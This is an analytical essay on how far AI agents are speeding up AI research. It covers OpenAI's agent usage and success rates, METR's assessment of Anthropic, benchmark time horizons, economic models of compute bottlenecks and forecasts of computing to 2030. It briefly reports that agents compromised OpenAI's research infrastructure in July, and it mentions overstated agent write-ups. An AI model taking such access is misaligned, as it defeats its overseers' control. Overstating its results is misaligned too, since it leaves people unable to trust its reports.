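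In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the time of subagents, which are agents started by other agents. A researcher could reach about that total by running four agents for just over six hours or by leaving one agent running day and night. Tunguz suggests reading the figure the second way.

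Agents did not necessarily do three times as much work as people. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so an agent-hour can accomplish more than a human hour, but an agent can also run all night without making any progress.

By the same reasoning as for October, average spending in August was at least $940 per researcher a day. Dividing that by the running time of 24.8 hours gives a rough cost of at least $38 per agent-hour, assuming that both figures cover the same people and days. That is about ten times the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported for their agents at Anthropic, but only a quarter of the cost of a person's hour.

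### What the agents do and how often they succeed

OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's scheme, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January the agents used most of their tokens on research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up a tiny share.

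People at OpenAI have also changed where they go for help. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. These declines are fairly good evidence that agents now fix many of the errors that used to delay experiments, because measuring them doesn't require anyone to judge whether an agent succeeded.

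OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete a task without human intervention. EconoTimes reports the following rates, grouped by how long the task would take a person.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varies even more with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for customers. One likely reason is that a failing training run shows up in a few numbers, while serving code has to fit into a large private system and run fast. If attempts were independent, an agent would need about 1.3 attempts per success at monitoring and four at serving code, and someone would also have to notice the failures.

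Many of the other successes involve human help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. If that was still true in October, when 35% succeeded unaided, agents completed at least 70% of these tasks with or without help. This estimate is rough because the two reports measure success differently, but it suggests that a short correction from a person is often enough for an agent to complete a task of this length that it would otherwise fail.

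OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction matters because agents working alone still fail at most tasks that take a person more than about two hours.

In the November report, researchers also said what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, 60% of the staff with agents would produce as much as the whole team without them. That would make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far less than 3.1 agent-workdays might suggest. If extra people add less than proportionally, the implied gain is smaller. The researchers would give up a smaller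 share of computing than of headcount, which suggests that they would miss computing more. All of this rests on answers to a hypothetical question.

### Other explanations for the increase

OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Agents probably contributed, because they write and launch experiments quickly. But the company's computing capacity also grew significantly over this period, and researchers with more processors would run more experiments even without agents, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much each contributed.

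Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can raise or lower the success rates. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will hand over more of those tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents haven't improved. Others may respond to better agents by giving them messier problems, which would hide some of the improvement. For this reason, OpenAI warns that its rates don't isolate changes in ability. The work itself also changed, with contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rising 77% between January and September as OpenAI hired and moved staff after the July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

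An AI classifier decides whether each task succeeded. In the September analysis, OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which can greatly affect the measured success rate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 32 clearly succeed, 38 clearly fail and 30 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. A classifier may also miss overstatements like those Epoch AI found in the InnovationEval write-ups, which took knowledge of the field to detect.

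The amount of code is an even weaker measure, because agents can easily write more code than a problem needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Epoch AI tried to measure the effort behind the code instead. It took the changes that 41 core contributors made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. If the estimates are right, AI must have helped on those days. Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built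 less or built something simpler. METR's interviews with speedrun contributors also showed that a model can badly misjudge effort from finished code, though in that case its estimates were too low.

### When OpenAI restricted its best model

Two sets of restrictions in the summer of 2026 give some evidence of how scarce computing is at OpenAI. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, and later restored it with much stricter rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

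The amount of computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Until August 6, most of the remaining computing for the Astra class, OpenAI's strongest models, was used to test the new safeguards. OpenAI still had the processors during these weeks, but researchers lacked an approved way to use them.

The second restriction, on August 7, applied only to Astra. OpenAI had early evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks, so it required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class work fell another 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the decline.

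These percentages also show how large the two groups were. If *A* is the Astra-class allocation before August 7 and *B* is everyone else's, then

*0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A*

so *B* is about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in these workloads, and it gave up more than half of them. Yet total use fell by only about 2%.

The simplest explanation is that researchers had more experiments ready than GPUs to run them on, so they filled the free capacity within days. If ideas or labor had been the limit, much of that capacity would have stayed idle. This fits the survey, in which researchers were more willing to lose people than computing.

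This isn't a clean experiment, though, because other teams were still recovering from the July shutdown and their use might have risen that week anyway. The figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning. The replacement experiments were probably less valuable than the ones they replaced, since researchers had given them lower priority. GPU allocation shows that the processors were busy, but it doesn't measure how much anyone learned.

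OpenAI concludes from the episode that a rule restricting one model leaves its processors free for other research, and that anyone proposing to slow AI progress therefore also has to consider where that computing would go.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether models are improving faster, rather than how much work agents do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

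The estimate rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about two years' progress, at the old pace, in one year.

The result depends on how METR analyzes the data.

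| Analysis | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure with all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on "around twice" and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

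METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. That is close to the 1.7 implied by OpenAI's survey, but both figures are too rough for the agreement to mean much. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, a condition that news reports left out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, says in its summary that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. Benchmarks made of well-specified tasks provide little evidence of whether models have become better at open-ended research, where METR found them much weaker in its own November tests.

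METR was more definite about computing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A company can speed up even when it is short of processors, if better ideas or fewer bugs let it learn more from each GPU-hour. METR's findings therefore don't show that computing is plentiful, and they are consistent with OpenAI's experience in August, when free GPUs had new users within a week.

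Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say which of them relied on redacted material. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. According to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

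*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August, and shows how much a public summary can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speedup of research from AI, though less than a doubling. Its central estimate in the private version was slightly under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

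The difference matters because rapid automation triggers consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Real tasks and benchmark time horizons

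Naam argues that agents are far less capable at real research than benchmark trends imply. He uses each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate its 80% time horizon on METR's tasks, which is the length of task the model completes four times out of five. He then compares these estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work.

| Benchmark-based estimate | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
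|---|---|---|
| The same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | 111 | 114 |
| Best models on September 1, 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The estimate for the best models is 26.7 hours. Dividing that by the ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or the METR trend predicts.

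His explanation is that a benchmark needs tasks a program can score, so it leaves out much of the messiness of real work. As he notes, METR recognizes the problem, and it added more open-ended tasks to its November set.

The success rates in the November report give a rough check on Naam's numbers. Assuming typical tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula for the chance of success fits the October rates with a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March rates give about 50 minutes and 13 minutes, so the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% result relies on extending the curve far beyond the data, but it agrees with Naam's figure and his claim of slow growth. Agents seem to have improved a lot at tasks they used to fail, without becoming reliable even on short ones.

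Naam's critics question the index. His method combines many benchmark scores into a single number and then converts that number into hours, and each step adds error. METR considered its direct measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The ratio of 133 is therefore much less certain than it looks. Still, the gap doesn't depend on the index. METR measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, on its own tasks. A year later, OpenAI's staff were using much stronger models and getting a shorter horizon on real work.

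Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate the best agents. This could explain why the ratio for the best models is about four times the ratio for the same models, but not the remaining factor of 33, which comes from comparing OpenAI's models with themselves. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on its own work, and Naam calls its redaction of METR's evidence irresponsible.

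The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Some requests in real work can't succeed, because the data don't exist, the agent lacks permission or the idea is wrong. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a share *q* of tasks is impossible, METR's formula becomes

*chance of success = (1 − q) ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

The next table uses a β of 0.8, the value implied by GPT-5's results, and gives each horizon as a percentage of what it would be if every task were possible.

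| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 42% | 76% |
| 15% | 18% | 64% |
| 19% | 2% | 55% |
| 20% | 0 | 53% |

If a fifth or more of the tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon, however capable it is. If just under 19% were impossible, that would be enough to produce Naam's whole factor of 33. A classifier that wrongly marked the same share of successes as failures would have the same effect. The 80% horizon on real work is therefore a poor measure of ability unless someone has checked how many of the tasks were possible.

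Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less. That horizon is 2.2 hours at OpenAI, while METR's November tests found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long. If METR's figure is also a 50% horizon, it is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's, and impossible tasks would account for less than a factor of two.

Task selection and timing could explain some of the rest. A researcher working with an agent may step in to save ten minutes, even if the agent would have managed alone, and the task then no longer counts as an unaided success. Researchers may also do the easy parts themselves, or delegate the problems they are stuck on. The task times may not be comparable either, because METR timed people who were new to the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimated 12 minutes for someone who knows the system, a newcomer might have needed an hour for the same task.

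## Economic models of computing as a limit

If agents made research labor unlimited while the supply of computing stayed fixed, AI research could speed up twofold, thirtyfold or without limit under the formula economists usually apply to this question. The result depends on how easily labor can replace computing. The only direct estimate from AI companies gave conflicting results, and nobody has yet made the measurements that would settle the question.

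Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how recursive self-improvement could turn into a "software intelligence explosion", an acceleration of AI progress that needs no additional hardware. The main objection is that testing new ideas requires processors.

### Labor and computing in one formula

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

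*Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)*

Here *Y* is the speed of research, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labor. Each is a multiple of its present level, so all three equal 1 today. The weight *a* is the importance of experiment compute at the start. If *a* is 0.5, increasing experiment compute by 1% speeds up research by 0.5%.

The exponent *r* determines the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − *r*). If the elasticity is 0.7 and wages fall 10% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimizing company would use about 7% more labor per unit of computing.

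When *r* is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other. As labor grows, *L^r* shrinks toward zero (with an *r* of −1, it is simply 1/*L*). Eventually only the computing term is left, and

*maximum Y = a^(1/r) × K*

The table shows how much faster research goes with more labor and the same computing, when *a* is 0.5.

| *r* | Elasticity | 2 times the labor | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
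|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No cap |

Epoch AI once argued that limited computing would stop a software explosion early. Tom Davidson reconstructs that argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The argument uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated for labor and capital in American manufacturing. That elasticity corresponds to an *r* of about −0.4, so even an infinite supply of brilliant agents would make research less than six times as fast. Estimates from other parts of the economy put the maximum speedup between about 2 and 100 times.

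The cap also depends on *a*, which should equal computing's share of research spending if companies divide their money sensibly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two thirds, based on OpenAI. This lowers the cap from 5.7 to 2.8 when *r* is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when *r* is −0.2.

The formula also treats labor and computing as separate, but agents run on processors too. According to OpenAI, the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The cap is proportional to *K*, so a company that moved half of its experiment processors to running agents would halve the cap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model, leaves the division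 of computing between experiments and agents to future research.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff. If companies minimize costs, the production function implies that

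*ln(computing ÷ staff) = elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + constant*

The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line through the data. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that labor's share of their spending fell. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, labor and computing would be good substitutes, and a fixed supply of computing would not cap research output.

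They then redefined the input as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because a company with larger models may need larger experiments. This number is the company's research computing divided by the computing it uses to train its models. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Labor's share of spending still fell, which now suggests that companies couldn't replace the increasingly expensive experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

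The table shows both estimates, along with some of the checks.

| Data | Input is computing | Input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar in every check. But an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is below 1, which makes the inputs complements. This would make little practical difference, because the cap would be over 300 with an *a* of 0.5.

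The data consist of only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they divided estimates of training computing by three, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. That makes the ratio of research to training nine to one instead of one to three. The definitions probably differ, but it's hard to be confident in either ratio.

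If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the elasticity wouldn't change. The bigger problem is that fixing the ratio means assuming the number of near-frontier experiments is constant. The data then can't show a company running fewer experiments as they became more expensive, so the low elasticity may partly reflect the assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

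Their other estimate has a different weakness. Taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the result, which shouldn't happen if computing is the right input. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### The case that computing binds late

Davidson thinks the most likely value of *r* for AI research is between −0.2 and 0, and that computing would therefore not stop an explosion in its early stages. He says the exact value within this range makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. From the table, it seems to matter sooner. With a thousand times the labor, research is 32 times as fast at 0 and 10 times as fast at −0.2, though even a tenfold speedup would be enormous.

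He argues in part that factories are a poor guide. Economists usually estimate *r* where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, but a software explosion would increase labor by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast with employees who all matched its best one as with employees who all matched its median one.

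Substitution also tends to be easier in the long run, because firms find new ways to use whatever is plentiful. Davidson expects fast agents to reorganize research in days or weeks. This assumes they could work out the best reorganization without many slow experiments.

Agents could also get more from each processor by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and testing ideas on smaller models, which earlier trials found helpful but not always reliable. Better algorithms would help as well. If they become twice as efficient, the same processors can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, and also twice as many agents. With *A* for the efficiency of the algorithms and *F* for the production function,

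*F(AK, AL) = A × F(K, L)*

Research effort then grows in step with *A*, whatever the elasticity, and the fixed cap disappears.

This doesn't work if useful experiments have to be close to the frontier in size. A company that doubles its efficiency will normally use the gain to train a better model, and experiments near the new frontier will need as much computing as before. The company could instead keep its models' ability constant and make them cheaper to run, but then it would have more agents but not smarter ones.

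Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments can't be essential, because algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even as the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because extra labor may have made up for the missing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year. Some of the measured improvement may also have come from larger training runs, as Epoch AI has since argued.

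Davidson's argument that a cap below 10 is implausible is also hard to assess. He bases it on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor. This is a judgment about the size of the cap, without separate evidence about *r*. He accepts that a skeptic could believe in a low cap.

### Is the formula right?

Another criticism concerns the formula itself, which treats labor and computing symmetrically. With equal weights, if unlimited labor can't make research more than six times as fast, neither can unlimited computing. The computing available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the labor by perhaps three or four. If *r* were well below zero, labor should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on computing as it got cheaper, but that share grew. Davidson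 has accepted this as a further reason to doubt values below −0.2.

This argument is good against the simple version of the formula, but weaker when the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has changed much less than the amount of computing, and a company has to spend more and more to keep it constant.

There is a similar dispute over a thought experiment in which a company has OpenAI's processors, but its staff think ten times as slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. The company would surely make much slower progress. It would be a strange coincidence if extra ability helped only up to the level of today's researchers.

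One reply is that the slow company would have processors to spare, while real researchers constantly ask for more. In August 2026, for example, when a restriction on OpenAI's best model freed GPUs, other projects quickly took them up. But this shows only that extra computing is valuable now. That is evidence about *a* but not much evidence about *r*, which determines what would happen with a hundred times the labor.

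### Growth without a cap

Even if *r* is zero and there is no cap, progress may not keep accelerating, because good ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research. If doubling the total research effort doubles the efficiency of algorithms, the returns are 1; if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. After full automation, progress accelerates as long as the returns stay above 1.

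Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in three areas of AI, and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty was large, and the ranges for two areas extended below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that at the central estimates, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else limited it.

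Computing changes this result. With an *r* of zero and two thirds of the weight on computing, multiplying labor by eight only doubles research effort. The effective returns are then a third of the original estimates, or about 0.4 to 0.6, and the acceleration dies out. Davidson, however, considers the returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion when *r* is zero. Even people who agree on the formula and on substitution can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the returns or about how much weight to put on computing.

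Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite limited computing. He defines an explosion as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more computing for training, in under a year and without new hardware. He published the argument as a rough research note and says further research could change his mind.

### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Some new algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Anson Ho discusses what this means for automated research in an essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His main evidence comes from experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues (2025) measured how much more computing the older LSTM design needed to reach the same prediction error as a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models.

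| Computing used for training (operations) | Advantage of the transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3 times |
| 3 × 10^16 | 26 times |
| 10^23 (extrapolated) | over 20,000 times |

Based on the two measured points, the advantage grows roughly as computing to the power of 0.42. Training computing has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so this invention's advantage would have nearly doubled every year without anyone improving it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the total gain to the transformer and one other change that depends on scale, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

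If an invention's benefit grows with the scale of training, agents with a fixed supply of computing would gain from it only once, at the scale that supply allowed. They might also fail to notice it, since an idea that matters enormously at frontier scale can look unremarkable in a small test. According to Ho, most models of a software explosion credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and so overestimate the returns to research.

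The evidence has a serious gap because the figure of 20,000 extends the trend at least five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, which used about 10^18 operations, or under 10^17 for the LSTM. Ho also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computing, which he thinks is easier to explain by better data. In one early case, developers trained a small model on the outputs of a larger one and kept 97% of its performance with 3% of the computing, not counting the computing used to train the larger model. If agents can keep improving data in such ways, scale matters less. They might also find many improvements that work equally well at every size, though Ho suspects that people would have found more of these already if they were common.

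Ho's essay also contains a point in favor of an explosion. He thinks the efficiency of AI software improves about tenfold a year, while earlier estimates of the returns assumed threefold. That is about twice the growth rate, so it would roughly double the returns for language models. With computing taken into account, they would rise from about 0.6 to 1.3, back above the threshold. Ho still concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought before. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%, toward the low end of Davidson's range.

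### Limits on dividing the work

A company with plenty of computing might still be unable to use a million agents at once. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI compares this to a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. Most growth models have no such limit, so in them enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any amount of time.

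In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) identifies two obstacles in AI research. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, so more processors allow more experiments at once but don't make a single experiment much faster. Agents also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

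Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computer science, shows how quickly waiting becomes a limit. If a share *s* of a project consists of steps that must happen one after another, then *n* workers can speed it up by at most

*speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)*

SkyPilot sped up *autoresearch* ninefold with 16 GPUs, which fits an *s* of about 5%. At that value, even an unlimited number of GPUs would make the search only about 20 times as fast. This is a rough illustration, since wasted experiments caused some of the shortfall from a sixteenfold speedup. The waiting would be much longer with frontier training runs, which can take three months or more.

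Trammell thinks the outcome depends on how fast people and agents improve the tools for dividing up research, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of agents grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

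*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the time needed to produce each new generation of AI. That time is very unlikely to shrink to almost nothing. Growth would therefore speed up as machines replaced people, hold steady at a much higher rate for a while, and then slow as possible improvements ran out.

Both obstacles have good replies. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training shortens each run. Agents are also easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs and a new copy needs no training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But identical copies tend to settle on the same few ideas, as Anthropic's nine copies of Claude did. Trammell expects developers to eventually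 make agents more varied, and he points out that smarter agents could speed up research even if adding more of them didn't help.

### Measuring the elasticity

Companies could avoid some of these disputes by measuring the whole feedback loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. Even if AI made the company's engineers four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, the gain was only 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point also seems to be rising, so the average could understate the recent gain.

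This calculation still requires an estimate of the elasticity, which determines how quickly the gain per point would fall as experiments became the bottleneck. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing. Ho and Whitfill had also proposed this for computing. The experiment would be expensive with people, so AI agents could take their place. The cheapest option is a survey that asks managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

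The survey could give a good estimate of *a* but probably not of *r*. With equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up work by 41% if the speedup has no cap and by 38% if it is capped at 5.7 times. No manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the labor, the speedups are 10 times and 3.9 times, which an experiment could distinguish. Agents make such an experiment possible for the first time, because a company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a week.

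Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to improve the NanoGPT speedrun. Varying the number of GPUs separately would help show whether progress slowed for lack of computing or because the agents got in each other's way. For example, groups of 1, 10 and 100 agents could each work for five days with 8 H100s and again with 80. Running all six combinations once would cost about $124,000 in GPU time at the November 2026 median price, plus the cost of the agents' own models, and researchers would need to repeat the experiment several times.

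The result would apply to a small model with a clear score. Finding out whether frontier research needs near-frontier experiments would require tests at frontier scale, which few organizations can afford. AI companies could help at much lower cost by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running agents. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring such reports. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much the companies spend running agents for research.

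## Forecasts of cost, coding ability and automation

Forecasts made in 2026 for the nearly complete automation of AI research range from 2027 to the 2030s. Small experiments should stay cheap regardless of chip supply, so the price of computing matters mainly for large ones. The forecasters disagree most about how much AI has already sped up research and what will limit research next.

### Computing until 2030

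The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects data centers to use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. In April 2026, it projected a rise from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours, with consumption by AI-focused data centers tripling to 465 terawatt-hours, according to the trade publication Enlit. The agency's November outlook, in *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), puts the 2030 total at 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

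Equipment limits this growth more than money does. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), five technology companies now invest more, largely in data centers, than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Yet the agency barely changed its outlook for 2030, because builders must wait for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines. Memory chips are also scarce, as is advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. The November outlook again lists packaging, memory and grid connections as limits. Investment in new factories and power equipment could allow faster growth after 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

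Computing will grow faster than electricity use, since newer chips do more arithmetic per unit of energy. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does 2.28 times as much arithmetic as an H100 on about 1.4 times the power, so efficiency rose roughly 60% in about two years. If that pace continues while AI data centers triple their electricity use, AI computing will grow about tenfold from 2025 to 2030, or almost 60% a year.

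That is much slower than some automation forecasts assume. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa assumes that computing will grow 2.6-fold every year until 2029. A leading company could expand its computing that fast for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but the whole industry couldn't. Price-performance has improved even less for renters. In November, arithmetic on a rented B200 cost only about 10% less than on a rented H100.

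The stock market may also slow construction. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), described investors' worries about financing and the returns on AI spending.

When share prices fall, companies raise less money from each share they sell, and nervous lenders may charge more interest. If a company borrows the price of a GPU and repays it over five years, an increase in the interest rate from 8% to 12% raises its yearly payments by 11%. The bigger effect would come from companies building fewer data centers, which renters would notice only a year or two later. Until then, a fall in AI investment could make GPUs cheaper to rent, because companies that cut their spending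 need fewer of them.

### Why cheaper computation need not mean cheaper rental

When GPUs are scarce, their rental price depends on what renters can earn with them. For a company that sells access to a model,

*revenue per GPU-hour = tokens produced per hour × price per token*

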